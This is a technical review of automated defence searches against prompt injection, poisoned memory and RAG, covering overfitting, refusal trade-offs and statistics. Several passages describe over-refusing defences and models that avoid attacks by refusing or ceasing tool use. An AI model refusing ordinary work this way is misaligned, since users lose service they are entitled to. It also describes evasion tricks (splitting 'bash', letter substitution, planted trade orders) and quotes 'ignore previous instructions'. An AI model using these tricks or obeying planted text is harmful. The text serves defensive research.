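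The detectors seem to have memorised details of particular attacks. Liang and colleagues let an attacker read the four detectors from the first experiment and rewrite 113 blocked attacks, with up to five tries each, as long as every attack kept its original target. In 50 cases, rewriting could not help because the detectors matched the target itself. Of the other 63 attacks, 38 got past the detectors. A real attacker could choose a new web address or account number, so the 50 attacks might not be blocked outside this test.

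### Policies and action rules

HARD splits a defence into a written policy, which the agent's model reads, and a list of gate rules, which block tool calls that match a pattern. After each round of attacks, a language model sorts the failures, sending those that need judgement to a policy writer and those with a recognisable dangerous command to a rule writer. The policy writer may merge and reword the whole policy, but the rule writer can only add rules. The prompts for both forbid copying task names or exact wording from the benchmark.

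The published algorithm never compares an updated harness with the previous one, so it cannot reject a bad update. It also learns only from successful attacks. Ruan and colleagues tried four different models as the writer. With GPT-5.5, the success rate of attacks through the agent's stored memory fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but utility under attack also fell, from 57.8% to 7.2%. An acceptance rule that included utility under attack could have caught this drop in utility.

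The researchers split each attack category in half and reported results only for the half the search had not used. They ran a separate search for each category, so the test attacks are new but come from the same category as the attacks used in the search. The table gives ASR for the undefended agent, the best of three hand-written defences in each row, and HARD with both policy and rules.

| Attack | Undefended | Best hand-written defence | HARD |
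|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 36.1% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned add-on | 60.5% | 39.5% | 7.4% |
| Harmful request, rewritten after each failure | 36.1% | 30.1% | 26.5% |
| Harmful request, spread over several turns | 30.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% |

These figures come from the paper's main results table. The accompanying text gives slightly different ones for the first four attacks (15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2% for HARD) and describes them as averages over four runs, while an appendix describes a single run. HARD is well ahead on the fixed attacks in both versions.

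The indirect-injection row is the most relevant to RAG. It amounts to one successful attack in 78 test cases, down from 16. However, the agent also finished fewer of the user's tasks under attack, 17.8% compared with 24.2% without a defence. Ruan and colleagues attribute the low rates to task difficulty, since no defence exceeded 25%, but some of the protection may have come from the agent doing less.

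HARD's lead over the best hand-written defence shrinks when the attacker adapts. The lead is 24 points on fixed harmful requests, 12 points on requests spread over several turns, and 3.6 points, or about three cases out of 83, when a second model rewrites each request in response to the agent's behaviour. Both adaptive tests involve a malicious user, so there is no adaptive result to compare with HARD's 1.3% on indirect injection.

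Ruan and colleagues also report results on the search cases, which makes overfitting unusually easy to see. In the multi-turn setting, a version of HARD that used only gate rules accumulated 97 rules in five rounds. ASR fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the search cases (11 fewer successful attacks out of 82), but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the unseen cases (two fewer out of 83).

One attack shows why such rules transfer badly. The attacker had the agent store "ba" in one variable and "sh" in another, then join the two and run the result, which starts the command-line program bash. None of the 18 gate rules then in force matched, because the word "bash" never appeared.

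A version with only the written policy had an ASR of 11.0% on the search cases and 4.8% on the unseen ones, so it showed no sign of overfitting. A policy in ordinary language can express far more than a list of patterns, so a larger search space does not always lead to more overfitting. The gate rules overfitted because they depended on surface features of the attacks, whereas the policy could describe what the attacks were meant to achieve.

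### Whole harness programs

EvoSafeHarness gives the search the most freedom. A model called the Designer writes both the policy text and the program that runs around the agent. It starts from an undefended harness and ideas from two hand-written defences, DRIFT and CaMeL. DRIFT checks each step against a plan, and CaMeL tracks where data came from and limits what the agent may do with it. The Analyzer sorts each candidate's failures by cause for the Designer to use in the next round. The search selects the candidate with the highest utility minus ASR.

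To guard against overfitting, Li and colleagues added a reviewer called the Criticizer. It reads a candidate defence's code and a description of the application, but not the test cases or earlier scores. It looks for the easiest way around each rule, such as renaming a file or rephrasing an instruction, and sends back any rule that would fail. The candidate runs on the development cases only after this review.

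The search tests candidate defences in stages to save money. On AgentDojo, a candidate first runs on five pairs of user task and planted attack, then on 15, then on 30. On another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, the search abandons a candidate partway only when the results show with confidence that its score is at least ten points below the score with no defence. When the researchers replayed 22 past searches, staged testing used 43.6% fewer tokens than their earlier schedule and picked the same winner as full testing every time.

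#### AgentDojo and the move to AgentDyn

The chosen harnesses averaged 0% attack success rate (ASR) and 82.8% utility across three models on held-out AgentDojo cases, compared with 27.4% and 71.5% for the undefended agents. The researchers' adaptation of CaMeL also reached 0% ASR, but with 41.0% utility. Every case contains a planted attack, so the utility figures measure utility under attack, which a defence can raise. Most of the improvement came from DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose ASR fell from 62.1% to 0% and whose utility rose from 58.6% to 89.7%. GLM-5.2 resisted every attack even without a defence.

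The search did not use these test cases, but they resemble the ones it did use because both sets come from a single AgentDojo attack template. The test set reportedly has 285 pairs, about 30% of the roughly 950 in the current benchmark. This suggests that the researchers split the benchmark by individual pair, in which case the same attacker goals probably appear in both sets.

The number of test cases is also uncertain. Several percentages in the DeepSeek results can't come from a whole number of cases out of 285. For example, 89.7% and 13.8% instead match 26 and 4 out of 29. The number of cases affects the precision of the headline result. If no attacks succeed in 285 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true ASR runs up to about 1%, compared with about 12% for 29 tries.

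Li and colleagues then ran the same harnesses, unchanged, on AgentDyn, where the agent has new tools and often needs to follow legitimate instructions in outside content. ASR was again 0%, compared with 12.8% undefended, and utility was 75.0%, compared with 73.3% undefended. CaMeL finished none of the tasks and DRIFT finished 38.9%. These results are good evidence that the harnesses do not simply ignore all outside instructions or block unfamiliar tools. They are weaker evidence that the harnesses resist unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers describe new tasks and tools but no new attack wording.

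#### The search with and without its reviewer

The best evidence about overfitting comes from DecodingTrust-Agent, where agents manage files, finances and telecom accounts. Each domain has a development set of 60 tasks and a held-out set of 100. The search scores candidate defences on 30 of the development tasks. Li and colleagues ran the search with and without the Criticizer. The table shows utility minus attack success rate (ASR), in points.

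| Domain | Development, with reviewer | Development, without | Held-out, with reviewer | Held-out, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65 | 65 | 69.0 | 50.5 |
| Telecom | 85 | 95 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| File system | 35 | 45 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

Without the reviewer, the winners scored the same or better in development but 9 to 31 points worse on held-out tasks. Anyone choosing by development score would have picked the wrong version in two domains and had no basis for choosing in the third. Comparing the two versions is more informative than comparing development scores with held-out scores. In the file-system domain, the reviewed harness scored 46 points higher on the held-out tasks than in development, probably because the two sets differ in difficulty.

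In telecom, the researchers traced the unreviewed version's higher development score to one rule, which protected personal data only when the agent used either of two named tools. The rule would have missed a tool that did the same job under another name. In the file-system domain, the Designer identified, without prompting, that its leading candidate depended on particular filenames, and it wrote two replacements that did not. The replacements tied with the original but took more resources to run, so the search chose the more brittle original. The finance result is harder to explain because an audit found no rules of this kind in either harness. The researchers also ran only one search per version in each domain, so chance may account for some of the difference.

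The attack success rate also depends on the choice of Designer. With the same protected model, four Designers produced harnesses with average attack success rates from 5.2% to 17.6%, while utility stayed between 83% and 87%.

#### What the search found

Across 15 combinations of model and domain on DecodingTrust-Agent, the chosen harnesses cut the success rate of indirect attacks from 40.4% to 7.4% and that of harmful user requests from 50.9% to 12.6%. Utility fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. Only two of the 15 harnesses still inspected incoming text for planted instructions, and both protected Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that resisted injection best. The rest relied on checking the agent's actions. In one case, a planted instruction turned an order to buy 45 shares into an order to sell them. The harness did not detect the planted text, but it blocked the sale because the user had asked to buy.

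A check like this works however the attacker words the instruction, so it is less likely to overfit. But it is hard to transfer to RAG, because the retailer's assistant only writes answers and there may be no action to compare with the customer's request. EvoSafeHarness made no progress where the harm was in what the agent wrote. Attacks that put a scam into an email the agent was supposed to send succeeded in 9 of 15 cases both before and after the search.

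### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

A search usually builds the defence it selects from many edits, and edits that pass testing separately can fail in combination. The preprint *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. One update to an agent's prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and a separate update to its memory adds a bank account to the list that the group can open. Each update is harmless without the other, but together they give Bob access to the account.

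To measure how often this happens, the researchers took pairs of updates to different parts of a harness and ran each task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe without the updates and remained safe and useful with either one alone. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, 22 of 157 such pairs (14%) became unsafe when combined. The figures were 2 of 11 on Agent-SafetyBench and 19 of 1,243 on Agent Security Bench. They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together but safe in every smaller combination.

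These updates came from methods for making agents more capable, with no attacker involved, so the rates may not apply to searches for defences, but the practical difficulty is the same. If a harness has three components with ten stored items in each, there are 1,300 ways to combine one item from each of two or three components, and every new item adds more. Scoring the complete harness after each edit, as EvoSafeHarness does, will catch a bad combination only if a development case triggers it.

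Enmo Safety describes a defence search in which a later version of the harness checks each request for attack patterns. If none match, it adds a clause saying that the request shows no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. The clause reduced needless refusals, but an attacker who disguises a harmful request by swapping letters for numbers avoids the patterns, so the harness adds the clause to that request too. On disguised requests, Khan and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 16% of harmful agent tasks with the harness and none without it. A second model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash, completed 28% with it and 12% without it. Rewording the clause so that it no longer described the request as harmless lowered the rates with the harness to 0% and 8%, but led to more refusals of harmless tasks.

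## How should attack success be weighed against false refusals?

An automated search needs a rule, called the objective, for deciding whether a defence that stops more attacks is better than one that refuses fewer harmless requests. The search's designers set the objective before it begins. The same candidates can rank very differently under another objective, and some objectives reward a system for refusing to work.

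### Three objectives

The simplest objective adds the two error rates and selects the candidate with the lowest total:

score = ASR + w × false refusal rate

One point of false refusals counts as much as w points of ASR. A system that refuses everything has an ASR of 0 and a false refusal rate of 1, so it scores w. An undefended system with a 50% ASR and no false refusals scores 0.5, so the search ranks it below the system that refuses everything if w is less than 0.5. A defence with a 10% ASR and 20% false refusals scores 0.1 + 0.2w, which is worse than refusing everything if w is less than 0.125.

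EvoSafeHarness, the search over whole harness programs, uses utility minus ASR, a version of this objective. Li and colleagues chose it partly because a search that minimises only attack success can produce a harness that appears safe because it refuses everything. Such a harness scores zero under their rule, which is usually but not always a poor score. DeepSeek V4-Pro's undefended ASR on AgentDojo was 3.5 points higher than its utility, so refusing everything would have counted as an improvement. This did no harm in practice because the search found much better harnesses.

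The weight also affects comparisons between serious defences. On another benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the hand-written defence SafeHarness cut average ASR from 17.2% to 10.5%, but utility under attack fell from 61.6% to 44.8%. SafeHarness is therefore worse than no defence unless one point of ASR counts for more than 2.5 points of utility.

A second objective is to minimise ASR under a cap on false refusals. The retailer might reject every candidate that refuses more than 1% of harmless questions, then choose the remaining one with the lowest ASR. This rules out a system that refuses everything, but it gives no credit for reducing refusals below the cap. The retailer would choose a defence with 4.9% ASR and 0.9% refusals over one with 5.0% ASR and 0.1% refusals.

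A minimum level of utility works like a cap. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes a utility-constrained tree search that builds on a harness only if it keeps at least 80% of the initial harness's successes on every measure of utility. Because the comparison is always with the initial harness, small losses can't accumulate from one edit to the next. *CounterSteer* (2026), which edits a model's internal activations to suppress injections, also requires each edit to pass a check on the model's capabilities.

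The third objective is to keep the whole Pareto front, which contains every candidate for which no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. People can then choose from the front, or it can guide what the search modifies next. Wang and colleagues do the latter once a harness has met their minimum for utility.

A weighted sum can miss good candidates on the Pareto front. Suppose three defences have ASRs of 20%, 11% and 0%, with false refusal rates of 0%, 5% and 10%. All three are on the front, but no weight w on false refusals selects the middle one, because it beats the first only if w is below 1.8 and the third only if w is above 2.2. Choosing the lowest ASR among defences with a false refusal rate of at most 5% would select it.

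### The objectives applied to AgentDyn

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in the preprint *AgentDyn* that earlier benchmarks make over-strict defences look useful. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require this, and each also depends on at least one helpful instruction from outside content. Pairing the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases, all built on one template that presents the injection as an important message.

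The table gives their results for GPT-4o, ordered by benign utility.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (injection detector) | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT (checks actions against a plan) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
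| PIGuard (injection detector) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter (removes tools the task seems not to need) | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent (limits access to tools) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI (injection detector) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL (fixes the program in advance) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Selecting for the lowest ASR alone would pick CaMeL, which completed no tasks. Requiring the defence to keep at least 80% of the undefended agent's benign utility would pick Prompt Guard 2, with an ASR of 27.2%. Lowering that requirement to 50% would pick DRIFT, with an ASR of 0.8%.

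The weighted sum is just as sensitive. With benign utility and ASR weighted equally, Prompt Guard 2 comes first, narrowly ahead of prompt sandwiching. DRIFT overtakes it if a point of ASR counts for at least 1.14 points of utility, and CaMeL comes first above about 36. These thresholds are rough, because one task changes utility by 1.7 points and only two tasks separate Prompt Guard 2 from prompt sandwiching.

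The Pareto front for benign utility and attack success rate (ASR) contains prompt sandwiching, Prompt Guard 2, DRIFT and CaMeL. CaMeL is useless here but stays on the front because it alone reached an ASR of zero. Anyone choosing a defence from a Pareto front therefore needs to set a minimum level of utility first.

How a defence compares with others also depends on how utility is measured. Prompt Guard 2 discards a tool's entire output when it detects an injection, so it seems to do no harm when there are no attacks, but most of the user's tasks fail under attack. Adding utility under attack as a third measure puts spotlighting on the Pareto front.

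CaMeL had zero utility and a zero attack success rate on all four models in the main comparison. It turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content, so it can't respond to what the agent finds later. ProtectAI's detector completed at most 1.7% of tasks because it couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. At the start, Tool Filter often removed tools that the agent needed later.

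When Wang and colleagues reran the benchmark with two other models, CaMeL again completed none of the 60 clean tasks and let through none of the 560 attacks. Their other reruns should be read with some caution, because Progent let through 510 attacks on one model, compared with 180 with no defence, which suggests that it may not have worked as intended in their setup. Only two of the hand-written defences would meet their 80% minimum on GPT-4o-mini. Both are simple changes to the prompt, and the better one still has an ASR of 31.6%. Their own evolved harness meets the minimum with an ASR of 3.0%, but the search that produced it used the same benchmark cases.

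CaMeL is useful in some settings, as its AgentDojo results showed. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences against attacks that adapt to them, found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced clean utility the most on four of five models.

Some changes improve one measure without hurting the other. In one EvoSafeHarness search, a general safety policy had lowered utility by 10 points and stopped no attack that the harness's other checks missed, so the search removed it. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to resist injection, had higher benign utility on AgentDyn than the original model (55.0% compared with 10.0%) and a lower attack success rate (9.0% compared with 11.9%).

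### How many refusals is one prevented attack worth?

An operator can work out a sensible weight from how often attacks occur and how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the retailer's assistant receives 10,000 questions a day, and 10 of them bring a planted instruction into the prompt. The retailer is choosing between two defences.

| | ASR | False refusal rate | Successful attacks a day | False refusals a day |
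|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | about 50 |
| Defence B | 1% | 4% | 0.1 | about 400 |

On a benchmark, B looks slightly better, because its two error rates add up to 5% and A's to 5.5%. In use, B prevents 0.4 more attacks a day, or two every five days, and refuses about 350 more harmless questions a day. That is about 874 extra refusals for each attack prevented:

(9,990 / 10) × (3.5 points of refusals / 4 points of ASR) ≈ 874

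The first factor is the number of harmless questions for each attacked one. The number of false refusals per prevented attack would fall to about 87 if attacks were ten times as common, and rise to about 8,750 if they were a tenth as common.

The same reasoning gives the weight for the weighted sum:

w = (harmless questions / attacked questions) × (cost of a refusal / cost of a successful attack)

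At this attack rate, setting w to 1 treats one successful attack as equal to 999 false refusals. With w below 0.5, refusing everything scores better than an undefended system with a 50% ASR. Such a weight makes sense only if one successful attack does more harm than 1,998 false refusals.

Some attacks do cost that much. If a refusal costs the retailer $2 in staff time and a successful phishing link costs $5,000, one attack costs as much as 2,500 refusals and B is the better choice. If the attack costs $500, A is better.

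When a successful attack is extremely harmful, both defences may be too weak. Suppose one attack does as much harm as 100,000 refusals, perhaps because it exposes the customer database. B would then do as much harm each day as 10,400 refusals, while an assistant that refused everything would do as much as 9,990. The retailer would do better to turn the assistant off, or to remove its access to the database so that a successful attack could do less damage.

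The retailer could also apply the strict defence only where attacks are likely. If all the attacks arrive in forum posts, and forum posts appear in a tenth of prompts, using B for those prompts and A for the rest would still prevent 0.4 more attacks a day but add only about 35 refusals, or 87 per prevented attack.

These calculations depend on error rates that are hard to measure. If B's advantage in ASR shrank from four points to one on new attacks, there would be about 3,500 false refusals for each prevented attack instead of 874. The false refusal rate is uncertain too. In a benchmark with 60 harmless tasks, one extra refusal raises the measured rate by 1.7 points, or about 167 questions a day for the retailer.

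Filters also make mistakes that never appear as refusals. In the preprint *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the side effects of four defences for an agent's long-term memory when no attack was present. One defence used a language model to judge each retrieved memory separately and drop any that looked planted. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but the agent retrieved ten per question, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found a good reason for dropping only two.

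The problem did not show up in accuracy, which changed by +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8), perhaps because many of the dropped memories weren't needed for the answer. A RAG filter that judges passages one at a time has the same problem. If it wrongly drops 0.5% of passages and each question uses five, about 2.5% of questions will lose at least one, assuming errors are independent.

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that this defence reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. But the defended and undefended systems used different models, and in a later check the change of model accounted for 2.9 of those points. The remaining 1.5 points were too small to distinguish from zero. An evaluator measuring how a defence affects accuracy therefore has to change only the defence.

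### Meeting an attack target by refusing

An ASR target with no limit on refusals can reward a RAG system for not answering. Yingyan He's master's thesis tested defences for LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves passages and also uses a graph of facts extracted from the documents, in this case UK building regulations. In the main defence experiment, planted documents targeted 72 of 150 questions. The planted documents made false claims about the regulations instead of giving the model instructions, so the experiment tested poisoning in the narrower sense.

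Before running any attacks, He registered that the defence would count as successful if it at least halved the attack success rate and brought it to 10% or lower. The undefended rate was 15.7%, so the halving requirement set the target at 7.9%.

The defence had three layers. The retrieval layer favoured passages from approved documents and pushed others out of the prompt. The graph layer removed relations that contradicted a table of official values. The generation layer used a small model to check each sentence of the answer against its cited evidence. If the evidence didn't support a sentence, the system withheld the answer and advised the user to consult the original text.

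The table shows five of the eight combinations. Clean accuracy covers the 78 unattacked questions, and refusals count as wrong answers in both accuracy columns.

| Layers in use | ASR | Refused, attacked questions | Correct, attacked questions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
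| Generation | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval and generation | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Six of the seven defended combinations met the target. The four that included the generation layer did so by refusing most of the attacked questions, and lost 58 to 74 points of clean accuracy. With all three layers, the attack success rate was zero, but the system refused 79.6% of attacked questions and answered 16.7% correctly.

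The generation layer did not detect the false claims. In the main experiment, it withheld answers only because the checking model could not confirm a sentence, never because that model had found a contradiction. Adding this layer to the retrieval layer removed the last 2.3 points of attack success rate but lowered clean accuracy by 60 points. If one question in a thousand were attacked, the added layer would lose about 26,000 correct answers for each attack it prevented.

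Measuring accuracy only on answered questions can hide how often a defence refuses. The combination of retrieval and generation layers was right on 84.0% of the attacked questions it answered, almost as often as the retrieval layer alone, but on 19.4% of all attacked questions.

The retrieval layer's results are much better, but the setting was favourable. The approved list contained all the genuine documents and none of the planted ones, so the layer did not have to judge what any document said. He later left a genuine amendment off the list to see whether the layer would hide it. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was listed. However, the amendment's wording, like the planted claims, had reached the model through descriptions in the graph, which the retrieval layer did not filter. A RAG system without a graph might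 lose new documents entirely until someone approved them.

He also registered a more demanding kind of cap, on lost accuracy. The 95% lower bound on the change in clean accuracy had to stay above −5 points, so an acceptable average wasn't enough to pass. The retrieval layer passed narrowly, with an average change of zero and a lower bound of −4.64. A variant that used a different part of the graph to judge passages lost 32 points and failed.

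*PIArena* (2026) reports a similar pattern for injected instructions. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, the undefended system had a utility of 0.28 without an attack. The Attention Tracker detector reduced both utility and ASR to zero. Another detector, DataSentinel, kept ASR to at most 4%, but utility without an attack fell to 0.04. PIGuard kept utility at 0.28 but stopped few attacks, lowering ASR on the combined attack only from 28% to 22%.

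*PISmith* (2026) tested defences with attacks trained against them, averaged the results over 13 benchmarks, and found that none was both useful and robust. Detectors are especially hard to compare because a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that some detectors were slightly robust, but that this robustness may disappear when developers tune them to an acceptable false positive rate. A fair comparison would first set every detector to the same false refusal rate.

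Fine-tuning can produce the same false success. In a small experiment described in an online forum post, a researcher trained several models to prefer responses that did not make the tool call an attacker wanted. One of them, Mistral Nemo, improved its resistance by 82 percentage points, but its tool calls on 89 prompts with no injection fell from 65 to 1. It rarely made the attacker's call because it had almost stopped using tools.

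The check on clean prompts distinguished this model from Llama 3.1 8B, which learned something more useful from the same kind of training. Llama resisted 84.4% of the 90 attacks, up from 22.2% before training, and still acted on all 89 clean prompts. In 73 of the attacks, it both resisted and called the tool that the user's task required. This is one person's experiment, and the clean check measured whether the model acted, not whether it completed the task correctly.

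### Overfitting the harmless cases

A search can overfit its harmless cases as well as its attacks. If the same customer questions appear in every round, a candidate defence can reduce false refusals with exceptions that fit only those questions. For example, a rule that never blocks passages about laptop returns would help on a development set full of returns questions. It would not help with harmless questions about repairs, and it would let the planted forum post through.

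Hand-written defences can also overfit to one set of harmless tasks. In the EvoSafeHarness comparison, Progent's average utility fell from 75.3% on AgentDojo to 9.7% on AgentDyn, and DRIFT's fell from 74.6% to 38.9%. The undefended agents did about equally well on both benchmarks, so the drops are probably due to AgentDyn's reliance on outside instructions and changes of plan.

Ordinary harmless text may not test a defence at all. One defence in Bhowmik's study searched each message for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It blocked none of 2,250 messages from everyday conversations, where such phrases are unlikely to occur. The same filter might block a security article that quotes an attack. Another defence blocked messages that did not come from the user. The dataset did not record where messages came from, and the software treated them all as the user's, so the defence's zero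 false alarms are not evidence of how it would treat a trustworthy outside source.

A useful benign set therefore needs harmless texts that resemble attacks, especially because some defences learn to refuse whenever certain trigger words appear. For the retailer, these could include a manual telling readers to disregard earlier steps, a policy page asking customers to confirm an order number, and a fraud warning quoting a phishing message. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's official interface is generally more trustworthy than the same instruction in a user review, so a good set would also include matching pairs of this kind, as Rai's did.

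As with attack families, the retailer should keep whole types of harmless text, as well as individual examples, out of the search. Otherwise a rule that exempts all fraud warnings could appear to generalise.

Difficult cases also need a separate score, because they would otherwise distort the estimate for everyday use. Suppose a defence refuses 20% of harmless questions whose retrieved documents resemble attacks and 0.1% of other harmless questions. If such documents appear in 1% of harmless questions, the overall false refusal rate is about 0.3%, or 30 refusals a day for the retailer. A test set split evenly between the two kinds would give a rate of about 10%, or 1,000 refusals a day. A search using that figure could reject a usable defence, while one that tested only ordinary questions would miss the 20% refusal rate on difficult ones.

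## Why does the best of many candidates look better than it is?

When a search keeps the candidate with the lowest measured ASR, that candidate won partly by luck, so its true ASR is usually higher than its measured ASR. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### Two hundred equally good defences

Suppose the retailer's search tests 200 candidates on 200 attacks each. Every candidate has a true ASR of 5%, and their results are independent. On average a candidate lets through 10 attacks, but it has a 0.9% chance of letting through three or fewer. The chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

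1 − (1 − 0.009)^200 ≈ 84%

The search will therefore usually pick a candidate with a measured ASR of 1.5% or less, although that candidate is no better than the other 199. On fresh attacks, its ASR would be about 5%.

An ordinary confidence interval gives no warning of this. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 200 it runs from 0.5% to 4.3%, which excludes the true rate. The formula is valid for a candidate picked before the test, but this one was picked because of its result.

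Testing more candidates makes the problem worse, though slowly. The lowest measured ASR would average 2.8% with 10 candidates, 1.4% with 200 and 0.9% with 1,000. Adding attacks helps more than testing fewer candidates. With 1,000 attacks instead of 200, the best of 200 candidates would average about 3.2%.

Real candidates differ in quality, so a winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, a preprint, adapt a standard formula for separating the two:

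average overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. κ is how far the best of K random draws lies from the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.0 for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 2.7 for 200.

For example, suppose 200 candidates have an average ASR of 20%. Their true rates have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and so does the measurement noise from testing each one on 200 attacks. The candidate with the lowest measured ASR would score about 9%, but its true ASR would be about 14.5%. It would still be better than average, but half of its apparent improvement would be luck.

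### How large is the margin of error?

A margin that covers all the candidates at once also covers the winner. If the retailer fixes one candidate in advance and tests it on n independent attacks, the probability that its measured ASR is wrong by at least τ is no more than 2exp(−2τ²n). With K candidates, all fixed in advance, the probability that any of them is that far out is at most K times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for τ gives

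margin = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

With 200 candidates, 200 attacks and δ = 0.05, the margin is 15 points. For a single candidate on a fresh set of 200 attacks, it is about 10 points. The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number. A search through all 14,641 settings of the retailer's four filters would have a margin of 18 points. Halving any of these margins takes four times as many attacks.

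This bound applies at any ASR, so it is loose when the rate is low. For the winner, with 3 successful attacks out of 200, it gives an upper limit of 16.5% on the true ASR. An exact binomial calculation, corrected for the same 200 candidates, gives about 7%.

A defence that stops every attack in a benchmark can also look better than it is. If none of n attacks succeeds, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true ASR at about 3/n, because n attacks that each succeed with probability 3/n have only a 5% chance of all failing. For 200 attacks, that limit is 1.5%. If the defence was the best of K candidates, the limit rises to about (3 + ln K)/n, which is 4.1% for 200 candidates and 200 attacks.

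Comparing two defences on the same attacks is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because only the attacks on which their outcomes differ affect the difference between their ASRs. If the defences have different outcomes on a share q of the attacks and their ASRs differ by Δ, the standard error of the difference is √((q − Δ²)/n). Suppose their outcomes differ on 20 of 200 attacks, of which the first defence stops 13 and the second stops 7. The first looks 3 points better, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 7.4 points better. The retailer would need about 420 attacks to distinguish a 3-point difference from zero.

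### When the search learns from its scores

The margin for K candidates assumes that someone listed all K before the test. In most of the searches described earlier, a model reads which attacks got through and writes the next candidate, so a different set of attacks would have produced a different list. For the guarantee to hold, K has to count every candidate the search could have written under any possible results.

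The number of possible candidates grows very quickly with each round. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) counts them by how much information each result reveals. Suppose the model is told only whether the search kept each candidate. There are then two possible second candidates, four possible third candidates, and so on. Ten rounds allow 1,023 candidates, and the margin on 200 attacks is 16 points. Two hundred rounds allow about 10^60, and the margin is 60 points, which is too wide to be useful. If the 200-round search stops early, after its fifth acceptance, the margin falls to 25 points because far fewer sequences of results are possible. A model that reads full transcripts gets much more information than one yes or no per round, so no useful guarantee remains.

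These are worst cases, and a real search will exploit only some of the chance patterns in its data. Gains from chance can still accumulate. A change that doesn't affect the defence's true performance will alter the outcome of a few attacks, and the search keeps the change if the benchmark score happens to rise. The next change then starts from a candidate whose score is already inflated by chance.

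Hu and Tang measured this effect in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. Each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. They then scored the final instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. In a pre-registered study with eight runs per setting, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 questions to select versions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. EvoSafeHarness scored its candidates on 30 development tasks per domain, which is close to the smaller of those two question counts. However, Hu and Tang's tasks were classification and arithmetic, with no attacks, so the exact size of the error may not carry over to defences.

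Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a published prompt optimiser that reads failed attempts and rewrites the instructions. The table shows its results when it selected prompts using 16 questions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Starting point | Task | Reported gain | Gain on unused questions |
|---|---|---|---|
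| Simple program | TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Simple program | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Simple program | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already strong program | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already strong program | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The last two rows resemble a search that starts from good hand-written defences. Little real improvement was left to find, so nearly all of the reported gain came from luck.

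A search can choose a good candidate even when that candidate's score is inflated. GEPA's reported gains were much more accurate with 256 questions than with the smaller set, but its real gains were about the same. Testing a candidate on the smaller set took fewer questions, so GEPA could test far more candidates on the same budget. In Hu and Tang's own loops, the larger set produced better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K.

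Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help either. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule finished 1.6 points behind one that kept any candidate that scored better, a difference that could be due to chance. A score inflated by luck may even restrain the search, because it makes the current version harder to beat.

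Hu and Tang got a better estimate of the gain by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions that had played no part in selection, which took a tenth of the resources used for the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

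#### Reusing a held-out set safely

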